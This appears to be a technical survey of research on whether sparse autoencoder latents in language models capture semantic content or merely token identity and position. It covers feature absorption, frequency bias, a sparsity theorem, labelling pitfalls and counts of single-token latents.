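# Whether sparse autoencoder latents separate semantic content from token identity and position

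## What it would mean to separate content from token and position

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a few active units from a very large set. Researchers call these units latents, or features, and often interpret each one as a concept. Some seem to fit that interpretation, such as a latent in an Anthropic model that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Many others respond to simpler properties, such as the current word or its position in the text. It remains unclear whether SAEs separate a text's meaning from these surface properties, and whether someone could recover that meaning from the latents alone, regardless of how the text is worded.

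### Tokens, the residual stream and position

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Each token in the vocabulary has its own learned vector, called its embedding. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, starts from that embedding and carries one vector per token position through its layers. This vector is called the residual stream. Every layer adds to it, first through attention, which brings in information from other positions, and then through a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that SAE researchers often use, the vector has 768 entries and passes through 12 layers.

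Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the vector at the word "bank" can still contain much of the embedding of "bank" many layers later, mixed with information that attention has added from the sentence. The architecture does not reserve some entries of the vector for the word and others for its meaning.

Information about a word's sense seems to build up over a model's layers. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of sentences that use one word in two senses, such as "space" meaning outer space or a gap between teeth. From about the sixth layer of GPT-2 small, the strongest SAE latent differed between the two senses more often than in earlier layers. Part of that rise may be noise, because the SAEs also reconstructed the deeper layers less accurately, and an SAE with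 random activations reached the maximum on this measure.

Word order needs a signal of its own, and transformers get it in one of two main ways. GPT-2 has learned position vectors, one for each of its 1,024 slots, and adds the vector for slot p to the embedding before the first layer:

x₀ = E[token] + P[p]

Position is therefore in the residual stream from the start. Rotary encoding, which the Llama and Gemma model families use, adds nothing to the stream. It acts inside attention, where the model compares a query vector q from position m with a key vector k from position n to settle how much m draws on n. Rotary encoding first turns each vector through angles proportional to its position, so that the comparison becomes

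(R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_(n−m) k)

With rotary embeddings, the attention score for a given query q and key k depends on their positions only through the distance n − m. But attention's output to the residual stream can vary with that distance, so positional information can still enter the stream. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a rotary model, have latents that track the distance from the start of the context, paragraph or sentence.

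### What the autoencoder does with the vector

Let x be the residual-stream vector at one token. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the SAE computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector f holds the activations of all the latents, which far outnumber the entries of x. For example, one public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small has 24,576 latents, while x has 768 entries. Row i of W_enc is the encoder direction of latent i, which determines when the latent fires. Column i of W_dec is its decoder direction d_i, which the latent adds to the reconstruction x̂ in proportion to its activation f_i. The full set of latents is called the SAE's dictionary.

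Training minimises the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖² under a sparsity constraint that leaves only a small number of latents active on any token (L0 is the average number). The common variants differ in the function σ and in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the loss includes a penalty λ‖f‖₁ on the total activation. The penalty also shrinks the latents that stay on.
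- TopK keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged above a learned threshold θ and zeroes it below, with a penalty on the number of active latents.

No term in the SAE's training loss refers to meaning. The SAE has to reconstruct the word, its position and its context from the same few latents, and a unit of squared error counts the same whichever of them it comes from. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes training one token at a time because it makes the same few latents encode vocabulary and formatting as well as meaning.

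### Four kinds of latent

Four invented sentences illustrate the terms. Sentence A, "Worried savers queued outside the bank," opens a news article. Sentence B, "Her mortgage application was still with the bank," comes a thousand words into another news article. Sentence C, "Two otters climbed out of the river onto the bank," opens a nature column. Sentence D, "Her mortgage application was still with the lender," comes as late in its text as B does. The clues to the last word's meaning come before it because, in GPT-style models, the vector at a token cannot depend on later tokens.

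Four idealised latents would behave as follows on the last word of each sentence:

| Latent | A: "bank", finance, early | B: "bank", finance, late | C: "bank", river, early | D: "lender", finance, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token latent for "bank" | fires | fires | fires | silent |
| Token-in-context latent for "bank" in finance | fires | fires | silent | silent |
| Positional latent for early text | fires | silent | fires | silent |
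| Content latent for lending institutions | fires | fires | silent | fires |

A token latent depends only on the current token. A token-in-context latent also depends on a certain kind of surrounding text, and the first published dictionaries already contained many of these. A positional latent tracks distance from some starting point, usually changing gradually rather than switching on and off as in the table. A content latent fires for a meaning across different tokens, wordings and positions.

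The token-in-context latent and the content latent behave the same way on sentences A, B and C and differ only on D. This limits what any test of word senses can show. For example, Minegishi and colleagues used 1,112 sentence pairs in which both sentences contain the target word, so a latent that separates the two senses of "space" could be either kind.

Real dictionaries are less tidy. In *From Tokens to Concepts*, Zong, Vast and colleagues (2026) built a search system that indexes passages by latents instead of words. They then matched its latents to the terms of a word-based system over 10,000 passages. For "bank", they show four latents on passages about financial banks. A fifth covers passages about a performer named Banks and about the Outer Banks, a chain of islands in North Carolina. Those passages seem to share a word form inside a name rather than a meaning.

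Zong and colleagues also sorted word-latent pairs using two conditional probabilities. A pair is an identity if the latent is present in at least 60% of the passages with the word, and the word is present in at least 60% of the passages with the latent ("canada" and "february" are examples). If the first figure is at least 60% but the second is at most 40%, the latent covers several words, and they call this synonymy. The reverse is polysemy, where several latents share one word. These categories roughly correspond to token, content and token-in-context latents. Because the counts are per passage, words that often appear together can be classed as synonyms even when their meanings differ. One "synonymy" latent, for example, covers soup, pepper and sauce. They also fine-tuned the encoder for search, so their figures do not apply directly to an ordinary SAE.

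A latent that responds to position can also appear to respond to something else. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) describes a group of latents that fired on "I" in sentences such as "I saw the cute cat", and so looked like pronoun latents. When the experimenters put "1." in front of the sentences, all of those latents fired on the "1" instead. They had been responding to the first token of the input, which was always a pronoun in the original templates. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, built a similar check into an automatic method for describing latents, which inserts a padding token at the beginning of a text and tests whether the shift matters.

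### Selectivity, invariance and readout

The claim that SAEs separate content from surface form can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Selectivity means that a latent fires only for the content. When the latent is on, the content is there:

P(content present | latent active) ≈ 1

Invariance means that the latent keeps firing when the token, the wording or the position changes:

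P(latent active | content present, surface form s) ≈ 1, for every s

The token-in-context latent in the table is selective but not invariant. A latent that fired on all business news would be the opposite, since it would fire on every mention of a lender but also on a lot of text about tax and oil prices.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), an early Anthropic study of a one-layer transformer, measured two related quantities, specificity and sensitivity. Its measure of sensitivity is weaker than invariance as defined here because it averages over the corpus, so a latent that fires on the usual phrasing and misses every rare one can still score well. The study also examined specificity more carefully than sensitivity, since its main aim was to rule out units that respond to unrelated things.

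Their best-known example shows that a latent can be selective for some content and still miss instances of it. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Yet in a random sample the latent failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic-script latent fired on exactly those instances. The "content" in this example is a script, which is itself a surface property, and they say they picked cases that were easy to analyse.

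So the dictionary had the information even where its main latent was inactive. This is the third claim, readout: one can recover the content from the whole set of latents even if no single latent is both selective and invariant. In the "bank" example, a token latent for "bank" and a latent for river scenery would be enough together, because both would be active for the river sense and only the token latent for the financial sense.

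Readout is the easiest of the three to satisfy, at least at a single token. Suppose a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, can detect some content in the original vector x using weights w. Substituting the reconstruction gives

w · x = Σ f_i (w · d_i) + w · b_dec + w · (x − x̂)

The first term on the right is a linear probe on the latents, in which latent i gets the weight w · d_i, and the second is a constant. Unless the reconstruction error in the last term lies along w, whatever was linearly readable from the model's vector is still linearly readable from the latents. An SAE could pass this test with thousands of latents each contributing a little, which wouldn't help anyone trying to understand the latents individually. A stricter test limits the number of latents. Gao and colleagues allowed only one. For each of 61 classification tasks, they fitted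 a separate probe to every latent and kept the best one.

Whole passages raise a further difficulty, because their content is spread over many tokens and researchers have to decide how to combine the latents. A readout can also succeed without capturing semantic content. A dictionary made up entirely of token latents amounts to a word count, and word counts are quite good at telling sports reports from financial news, so a convincing readout must still work when the vocabulary changes.

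### Labels, and why the answer matters

People usually read a latent's auto-interpretation label, a short description written by another language model, rather than examine its activations at length. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes the standard method as prompting a model to summarise the texts that activate the latent most strongly. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave their labelling model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. Labels based only on the most strongly activating excerpts were often concise but missed the rest of the latent's range, while sampling evenly across activation strengths could produce labels too broad to be useful.

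The token latent for "bank" is an example. If most banks in the corpus are financial, most of the latent's top excerpts will be too, and its label may well be "financial institutions". The usual scores may not reveal the mistake. In the detection test of Paulo and colleagues, a scoring model uses the label to pick out the excerpts that activate the latent. "Financial institutions" should do well against random excerpts, because few of them mention lenders or riverbanks. Exposing the mistake takes excerpts like sentences C and D, which someone has to look for. Paulo and colleagues did find a way to spot the opposite mistake, a label that gives the token and ignores the context. Such a label can do well on fuzzing, where the scorer judges whether the right tokens are marked, but comparatively badly on detection.

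Both kinds of error occur in practice. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" still scored highly for it because the scoring rule gave recall a lot of weight. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent labelled "third-person singular verbs" that actually fired on the word "Hates" in film titles, though this is a showcase example from a paper proposing a rival labelling method. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) picked out latents in GPT-2 small that one word and its variants dominate. The label contained the word for 64% of these latents, compared with 8% of other latents. Some of the remaining 36% of labels may paraphrase the word accurately, but a reader cannot tell from the label alone. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critique of feature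 labelling and steering, repeats the advice to treat automatic labels only as hypotheses, which seems right.

The problems a wrong label causes depend on how the latent is used. Suppose a bank's compliance team monitors a latent labelled "fraud" that in fact detects the word "fraud". The team will get a false alarm from a training manual that uses the word and miss a fraud that nobody names. A wrong label causes a similar problem in steering, where an engineer adds a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream to change the model's output. The intervention may make the model more likely to use the word without making it more likely to express the idea.

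Evidence on the three claims comes from the training objective, from counts of latents that follow tokens or positions, and from experiments that change the wording, language or script while keeping the meaning fixed. Planted tokens and untrained networks serve as controls. Other researchers have redesigned the dictionaries to keep content separate, or have tried to read the content of a whole passage from its latents.

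## Why sparse training may favour common tokens over content

An SAE's training loss does not distinguish token identity from semantic content, so any bias towards tokens must come from the activations SAEs train on or from the limit on active latents. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, attribute it to the activations, where common tokens occur so often that memorising them is an easy way to lower the loss. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, attribute it to the limit, and prove a theorem about which parts of an activation survive it. Both effects are probably real, but neither is specific to tokens, since the first favours anything frequent and the second anything stable.

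### Common tokens dominate the loss

Standard training averages the reconstruction error over all token positions with equal weight, as Wang and colleagues describe. Grouping the positions by their current token t gives

average loss = Σ_t p(t) · (average error on token t)

where p(t) is the token's share of the text. A latent that fires on a share p of positions and removes an amount Δ of squared error each time therefore lowers the loss by pΔ. Suppose that "the" makes up 5% of the text and that insurance fraud comes up at one token in 100,000. To be worth as much as a latent for "the", a latent for insurance fraud would have to remove 5,000 times as much error whenever it fired.

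Dooms and Wilhelm extend this reasoning to n-grams, short sequences of tokens. In OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, many n-grams are more than a million times as common as an arbitrary one. Statisticians call the general problem imbalanced regression, in which a model that minimises squared error does worse on rare targets.

For the argument to hold, a token must be frequent and its vectors must also stay similar across contexts, even in deep layers, where they depend on all the preceding text. The exact vector that "bank" produces as the first word of a text can occur only at that position. Dooms and Wilhelm trained their own SAEs on contexts of 256 tokens, so such first-position vectors made up roughly one in 256 of the training examples. If every later "bank" produced a completely different vector, the SAE would have no common target to memorise.

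### How closely activations resemble their tokens

To test this, Dooms and Wilhelm took the residual-stream vector at the last token of about 38,000 prompts, at each layer of several models. They compared each vector with the ones the same model produces when given only a start-of-text marker and a single token. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

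The vectors in context were very similar to single-token vectors in all the models and layers. The prompt's last token was often nearly the best match. In more than 20% of prompts, it was the best match in the entire vocabulary, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. This held even for Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens.

They also measured the similarity to the prompt's first token as a control, because a model's activations can share a large component whatever the text. If that component made up 80% of each vector's squared length, two otherwise unrelated vectors would have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The SAE can reproduce a shared component with its decoder bias b_dec, without using any latents. The raw similarity to the last token therefore overstates the case, and the relevant measure is how much it exceeds the similarity to the first token. The best-match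 result is more convincing, since a shared component raises the scores of all the candidates together.

High cosine similarity to the single-token vector is good evidence that the last token predicts much of a vector, but it can't show that the vector lacks content, or that a latent which reconstructs it represents only the word. At a cosine of 0.9, 19% of the vector's squared length is perpendicular to the single-token vector, and that remainder could hold everything the sentence adds about the bank. The single-token vector can also contain meaning. By layer 8 the model has already processed the token, so the vector for "lender" alone probably includes information about lenders as well as the word's identity.

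The same comparison with more context suggests that the remaining information is mostly local. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens alone generally gave an adequate approximation of the full vector at every layer. An SAE could therefore reconstruct most vectors adequately by learning common phrases, although the average similarity is weak evidence about the occasional token whose meaning depends on something a page earlier.

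### Evidence that SAEs memorise common tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm next fed single tokens into a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. At layers 5, 8 and 11, reconstruction error was lower for tokens that were more frequent in OpenWebText. More frequent n-grams also activated fewer latents. Both results would be expected if the SAEs had memorised common tokens and n-grams.

Among the 92,000 most common token pairs, error also fell as frequency rose, but less steeply. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest that common pairs consist largely of common tokens, whose directions the SAE already covers. That is plausible, but it means the evidence for memorised pairs is weaker than for memorised tokens.

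This evidence is all correlational, so common tokens might be easier to reconstruct for another reason, such as their vectors lying closer to the average. A direct test would be to train the same SAE on text with more even token frequencies and check whether the pattern disappears.

A single failure case from images, which involves no tokens, offers some support. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes SAEs for a set of bird photographs, very few of which show birds with purple underparts. The attempt to match a latent to that attribute failed, apparently because the attribute was too rare for the SAE to learn a dedicated latent. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) argues that a single target firing rate for all latents could suppress rare features such as "marmoset" or overwhelm common ones such as "cat", so its proposed algorithm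 gives different groups of latents different targets.

If frequency causes this bias, rare words should be represented as poorly as rare ideas. A common topic could be represented better than either, since business news covers far more tokens than the word "lender" does. The rarity of a token might even lead to latents that seem to represent content. Dooms and Wilhelm found that the most common tokens get their own latents, while less common tokens share one with tokens of similar meaning. A latent shared by "lender" and "creditor" would fire for one meaning across two words. Such sharing may not last as dictionaries grow, since each latent in their larger SAEs responded to fewer single tokens.

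Some latents at layer 8 also responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm judged these to be more semantic. The imbalance can therefore explain why so much of a dictionary's capacity goes to tokens, but it doesn't imply that content latents are absent. Because of this imbalance, they propose storing a fixed vector for each token outside the dictionary.

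### A theorem about what sparsity discards

Ma and colleagues start from a different problem, which concerns the search for "reasoning features". Researchers often look for these by comparing texts that reason step by step with texts that don't. Reasoning texts also share certain words, such as "wait", so researchers could mistake a latent for one of these words for a latent for reasoning. The theorem gives a reason to expect this mistake even if the dictionary contains all the right directions.

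They model an activation as

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g stands for the rest of the content, spread over k−1 further directions v₂, …, v_k. All k directions are perpendicular unit vectors. The coordinates of g are independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and variance 1/(k−1), so the content part bg has an average squared length, or energy, of b² however many directions it occupies.

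The dictionary W consists of exactly these k directions. An ideal decoder then chooses the code z that minimises

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Because the directions are perpendicular, this splits into a separate problem for each one. If h has the value x along some direction, the best code moves x towards zero by λ/2, and sets it to exactly zero if |x| is no more than λ/2. The cue loses λ/2 once. A content coordinate has a typical size of only b/√(k−1), which shrinks as the content spreads out, while the threshold stays where it is. Measured in units of that typical size, the threshold is

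u = λ√(k−1)/(2b)

The theorem says that the expected energy of the content part of the code, as a share of b², is at most

Ψ(u) = √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2)/u

This is an upper bound. The exact share is 2[(1 + u²)(1 − Φ(u)) − uφ(u)], where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. With λ/b = 0.5, the numbers are as follows:

| Content directions (k−1) | u | Bound Ψ(u) | Exact share | Average number of content directions above the threshold |
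|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | above 1 | 0.66 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | above 1 | 0.42 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.014 | 0.0024 | 1.2 |
| 400 | 5 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0002 |

For comparison, a cue as strong as all the content combined (a = b) keeps 56% of its energy in every row. At 400 directions, almost none of the content remains in the code, although the activation contained as much content as cue.

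### What the theorem assumes

The top rows of the table show the most important limit, which is that content in one or a few directions largely survives. If a language model had a single direction for lending institutions and used it at a steady strength in every context, that direction would correspond to the theorem's v₁, and the SAE would keep it. In the theorem, sparse training penalises variation spread over many directions, whether it comes from meaning or from anything else.

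"Content" is also an odd name for g in the sense used here. Ma and colleagues define g as what varies between equivalent versions of the same reasoning, including phrasing, the division into steps and local rhetoric. Much of that is surface form. A meaning that stayed fixed across paraphrases would belong with the stable part. The theorem counts against content latents only if the model represents the meaning itself in a scattered way that changes with the wording. That may be true of reasoning, but it is an empirical claim.

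The Gaussian assumption makes the content as hard to compress as possible, because the content's coordinates have no recurring pattern. Real dictionaries are much larger than the theorem's and can include latents for recurring combinations of directions. Suppose the content came in 50 fixed patterns, each spread over the same 400 directions. Fifty latents could represent it with one active at a time, and that latent's activation would be far above the threshold. The theorem's dictionary contains only the k perpendicular directions, so it has no such latents.

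The total energy b² also has to stay fixed as k grows. If each new direction added its own energy, the typical coordinate would stay the same size and u would not rise.

Finally, the striking numbers depend on the L1 penalty. Ma and colleagues prove a similar bound for TopK with K active latents:

share of content energy ≤ K/(k−1) · (2 log(2(k−1)) + 2)

With K = 50 and 400 content directions, the right-hand side is about 1.9, so the bound is uninformative, because a share can't exceed 1. For K = 50, it drops below 1 only beyond about 840 directions, more than the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream. The 50 largest of 400 independent Gaussian values actually hold about half of the total energy. Half is a generous estimate for a real TopK SAE, whose 50 latents must also represent everything else in the activation, but it is still far more than 4 × 10⁻⁸.

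Unlike both versions, real SAEs learn their dictionary, and their encoder computes the code in one pass without solving for the best one. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model SAE training. They offer the theorem as motivation for their experiments with planted cue words, and it seems right to treat it that way.

### Feature absorption

A token latent can also displace a more general latent without the reconstruction losing any content. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports an example in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent fires on most tokens that start with "s" and appears to detect that letter, but it does not fire on "short". A latent that fires on variants of the word "short" is active there instead.

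The "short" latent was supplying the "starts with S" information in place of the main latent. Its decoder direction is only slightly aligned with the "starts with S" direction that a linear probe finds (a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's), but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the reconstruction. Switching it off had by far the largest effect of any latent on the model's ability to name the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

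They call this feature absorption, and their proof shows why a sparsity penalty encourages it. Let f₁ stand for "starts with S" and f₂ for "short", as perpendicular directions of length 1. Whenever f₂ is present, so is f₁. Now give the two latents these weights, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

latent 1: encoder f₁ − δf₂, decoder f₁

latent 2: encoder f₂, decoder f₂ + δf₁

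On the word "short", the activation is f₁ + f₂. Latent 1 fires at 1 − δ and latent 2 at 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, while the total activation is 2 − δ. Full absorption therefore gives the lowest total activation, and it leaves latent 1 inactive on "short". In a toy dataset where f₁ occurs in 25% of inputs and f₂ in 5%, the average total activation falls from 0.30 to 0.25. In the proof, latent 2 can have a longer decoder direction than latent 1. If both must have length 1, as in many SAEs, the average falls only to about 0.27.

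A small SAE trained on such data behaved as the proof predicts, but it recovered every feature correctly when the features occurred independently. Weaker absorption appeared even when the specific feature came with the general one only 95% of the time. Chanin and colleagues then found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it includes only cases where the general latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates.

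The difference from Ma and colleagues' effect determines whether a probe can recover the content. Absorption moves the information to another latent but keeps it in the reconstruction. This damages invariance, but a probe on all the latents can still recover the content. In the theorem, the content is lost from the code, so no probe on the latents can recover it.

The same logic should apply to meaning as well as to first letters. The word "lender" nearly always comes with the idea of a lending institution, so a latent for the word could absorb the idea. The content latent would then not activate on one of its clearest instances. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the absorption test from letters to families of concepts in GPT-2, which is closer to testing semantic content.

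Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for almost the opposite effect, in which a general direction such as "fruit" replaces separate latents for apple, banana and pear. Suppose m specific features are active at once, and each consists of the shared direction plus a part of its own with length α. At a cost of λ per active latent, coding them separately costs mλ. Coding only the shared direction costs λ plus an error of α²m, so it is cheaper when

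λ > α²m/(m − 1)

When only one feature is active, the general latent always gives a higher loss than the specific one, because it incurs the same sparsity penalty and adds reconstruction error. A single token usually names one fruit, so training probably favours general latents only weakly at that token.

Absorption also complicates counting token latents. The "short" latent fires like a plain token latent, but its decoder direction carries spelling information and, Chanin and colleagues suspect, other concepts related to the word. A high count of such latents may therefore overstate how much content the dictionary has lost.

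## How many latents respond to a single token

Counts of token latents vary widely, even for the same SAE. Dooms and Wilhelm found that 76% of the latents in a public SAE at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, or about 18,700 of 24,576, fire on at least one token when the model reads it without context. Cho and colleagues found only one single-token latent in the same SAE. Both counts can be right, because Dooms and Wilhelm's condition is far easier to meet than Cho and colleagues' definition.

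The number of latents that respond to a single token matters to anyone who has to interpret them. In 2026, Anthropic described many SAE features as "boring" for safety work because they follow syntax or the particular tokens a model uses to express a decision.

### Feeding the model one token at a time

Dooms and Wilhelm gave the model a start-of-text marker followed by a single token and recorded which latents fired. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens.

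Dooms and Wilhelm also used the lone-token responses to predict which tokens activate each latent. Among the latents that fired at all, the top token matched for 39% and at least one token matched for 66%, or about 30% and 50% of the whole dictionary. Their main estimate is that 35–45% of the latents in this set of SAEs reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. The two groups must overlap, since together they exceed 100%. They don't show how they derived either estimate, so both are best treated as rough.

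A small hand-labelled sample gives a similar result. Of the first 21 latents at layer 8, nine (43%) were labelled as responding to one token, such as "Pier" or "told". With so few latents, the true share could be from about 25% to 63%. Four more were labelled as collections of tokens, including "weeks/months/years" and "solved, addressed, resolved". The paper concludes that more than half of the 21 are uninteresting reconstructions, but this is true only if the collections count as uninteresting. A latent that fires on "solved", "addressed" and "resolved" could just as well represent the concept of dealing with a problem.

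The 76% figure has the same weakness. It includes any latent that fires on at least one token in 50,000. A content latent for lending institutions would probably fire when "lender" appears by itself. A latent for early positions could qualify too, since the lone token always comes right after the start marker. Some activations may also be noise. Dooms and Wilhelm note that a weak activation probably means the latent has detected nothing, and they recommend a minimum threshold.

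They also measured how much context a latent needs, which is more informative. Using SAEs they trained themselves, they took the text that activated each latent most strongly and gave the model only the text's last token, then its last two, and so on. They recorded the shortest ending that made the latent fire at all and the shortest that brought it to 90% of its maximum. Very short endings made the latents fire at layer 5, but some latents at layer 10 needed longer ones.

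The two thresholds can classify the same latent differently. Suppose a latent fires at 1 on "bank" alone and at 10 on "Two otters climbed out of the river onto the bank". It fires on the token alone, but nine tenths of its activation in the sentence comes from the context.

### A stricter definition

Cho and colleagues set out to find latents that one vocabulary item and its variants dominate. For each latent, they took the 20 entries in its list of top activating tokens and calculated two numbers. The gap ratio compares the two highest activations, v₁ and v₂:

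gap = (v₁ − v₂)/v₁

Lexical purity is the share of the 20 entries that the most frequent token fills:

purity = (number of entries that are forms of that token)/20

Forms of a token include versions with different capitalisation or without the leading space and, in practice, inflections such as "comments" for "comment". A latent qualifies if it has a gap of at least 0.3, a purity of at least 0.6, and a top token that begins with a space. The space requirement is meant to exclude word fragments.

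Three invented latents show how this works:

| Latent | v₁ | v₂ | Entries that are forms of "bank" | Gap | Purity | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires unevenly on "bank" and on some other words | 10 | 6.5 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.70 | yes |
| Fires equally on every "bank" and on nothing else | 10 | 9.8 | 20 | 0.02 | 1.00 | no |
| Fires unevenly on "bank", only in texts about rivers | 10 | 6.5 | 20 | 0.35 | 1.00 | yes |

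The latent in the middle row is the best token latent of the three, but it does not qualify. When most of the list is forms of one word, the top two entries will often both be forms of that word, and the gap between them then measures how unevenly the latent responds to those forms. The latent in the bottom row depends on context but still qualifies, because the calculation excludes the occurrences of "bank" where it does not activate.

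Cho and colleagues found 364 qualifying latents in GPT-2 small. They report this as 1.48%, but the 364 come from all twelve layers and the percentage divides them by the width of one layer. As a share of all 294,912 latents, they make up about 0.12%. The thresholds matter even more than the denominator:

| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Whole words only | Latents | Divided by one layer's width | Share of all twelve layers |
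|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.4 | no | 12,847 | 52% | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | no | 7,171 | 29% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | no | 4,227 | 17% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |

At the chosen thresholds, the whole-word rule alone removes 91% of the latents that pass the other two tests. It excludes punctuation and fragments such as "ing", although a latent that fires on every comma is as much a token latent as one that fires on every "bank". The count also depends on the source data, since the same thresholds gave 164 latents when Cho and colleagues exported the activations again and used the top ten entries.

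### What layer 0 reveals about the definition

Of the 364 latents, 331 (91%) are in layer 0. Layer 1 has 17, and no later layer has more than four. Cho and colleagues interpret this as the model encoding token identity before attention mixes in information from elsewhere.

Layer 0 provides a check on the definition. In this set of SAEs, "layer 0" is the input to the first layer, so the vector is just the token embedding plus the position vector, and no latent there can depend on the surrounding text. Yet only 1.35% of the layer's latents meet the definition. Many of the others may respond to several tokens, follow position or never fire, and some may fire too evenly to have a large gap. Since so few latents meet the definition even without context, a low count in a later layer is poor evidence that its latents use context.

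About two thirds of the 331 latents respond to tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, compared with 27% of the layer's other latents. Only 5.7% respond to the 1,000 most common tokens, compared with 20% of the others. This is odd if training favours common tokens, as Dooms and Wilhelm argue, because the most common ones should then get dedicated latents first. Cho and colleagues' suggestion that the model can represent very common words through context can't explain the pattern, because this layer has no context. Common words may instead have their own latents that fire too evenly to pass the gap test.

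### Dictionary width

Both studies found that larger SAEs have more latents for individual tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm ran their lone-token test on SAEs of increasing size for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, counting only activations above 5. The smallest SAEs were too small to have latents that respond to only one or a few tokens. Latents in medium-sized SAEs responded to several tokens, and those in larger SAEs were more specific.

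Cho and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs with widths of 4 to 32 times the model's 768 dimensions. The share of single-token latents rose from 0.8% to 1.48%, roughly in proportion to the width raised to the power 0.3. Because the dictionary also grew eightfold, the number of these latents grew about fifteenfold. An engineer who uses a larger dictionary to find subtler content should also expect many more single-token latents.

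### Model scale and SAE family

Cho and colleagues examined 3.9 million latents from six models and three families of SAEs. The first family combines the GPT-2 SAEs with GemmaScope, Google DeepMind's collection for the Gemma models. The second is LlamaScope, which covers Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size. The third consists of BatchTopK SAEs from the research community, which limit the number of active latents across a batch of tokens.

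Measured by gap and purity, the share of latents that respond to a single token falls from 1.48% in GPT-2 small to 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. If all three percentages are of the latents in one layer, the Gemma ones correspond to only about 77 and 23 latents. The LlamaScope autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B have almost none, a 46-fold difference from Gemma-2-9B. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, apparently an earlier version of the study, gives the same factor for layer 0 alone.

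Much of this difference appears to come from the test. Cho and colleagues say that converting LlamaScope from TopK to JumpReLU changed the distribution of its activations. LlamaScope's gap ratios reach about 0.17, below the 0.3 threshold, while GemmaScope's reach 0.76.

They therefore also used a test that needs no activations, called decoder alignment. For each latent, they measured the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the embedding of every token. They selected the latent if its best match had a cosine above 0.2 and stood out from the runner-up more clearly than in 99% of that layer's latents. Dividing their counts by the total number of latents gives a different picture:

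| Model and SAE family | By gap and purity | By decoder alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 0.47% | 2,626 of 425,984 (0.62%) |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 0.14% | 3,759 of 688,128 (0.55%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | almost none | 2,872 of 1,048,576 (0.27%) |

The 46-fold gap between families shrinks to a factor of two, and the drop between the two Gemma models nearly disappears. In layer 0, decoder alignment finds 82 latents in the 2B model and 76 in the 9B model.

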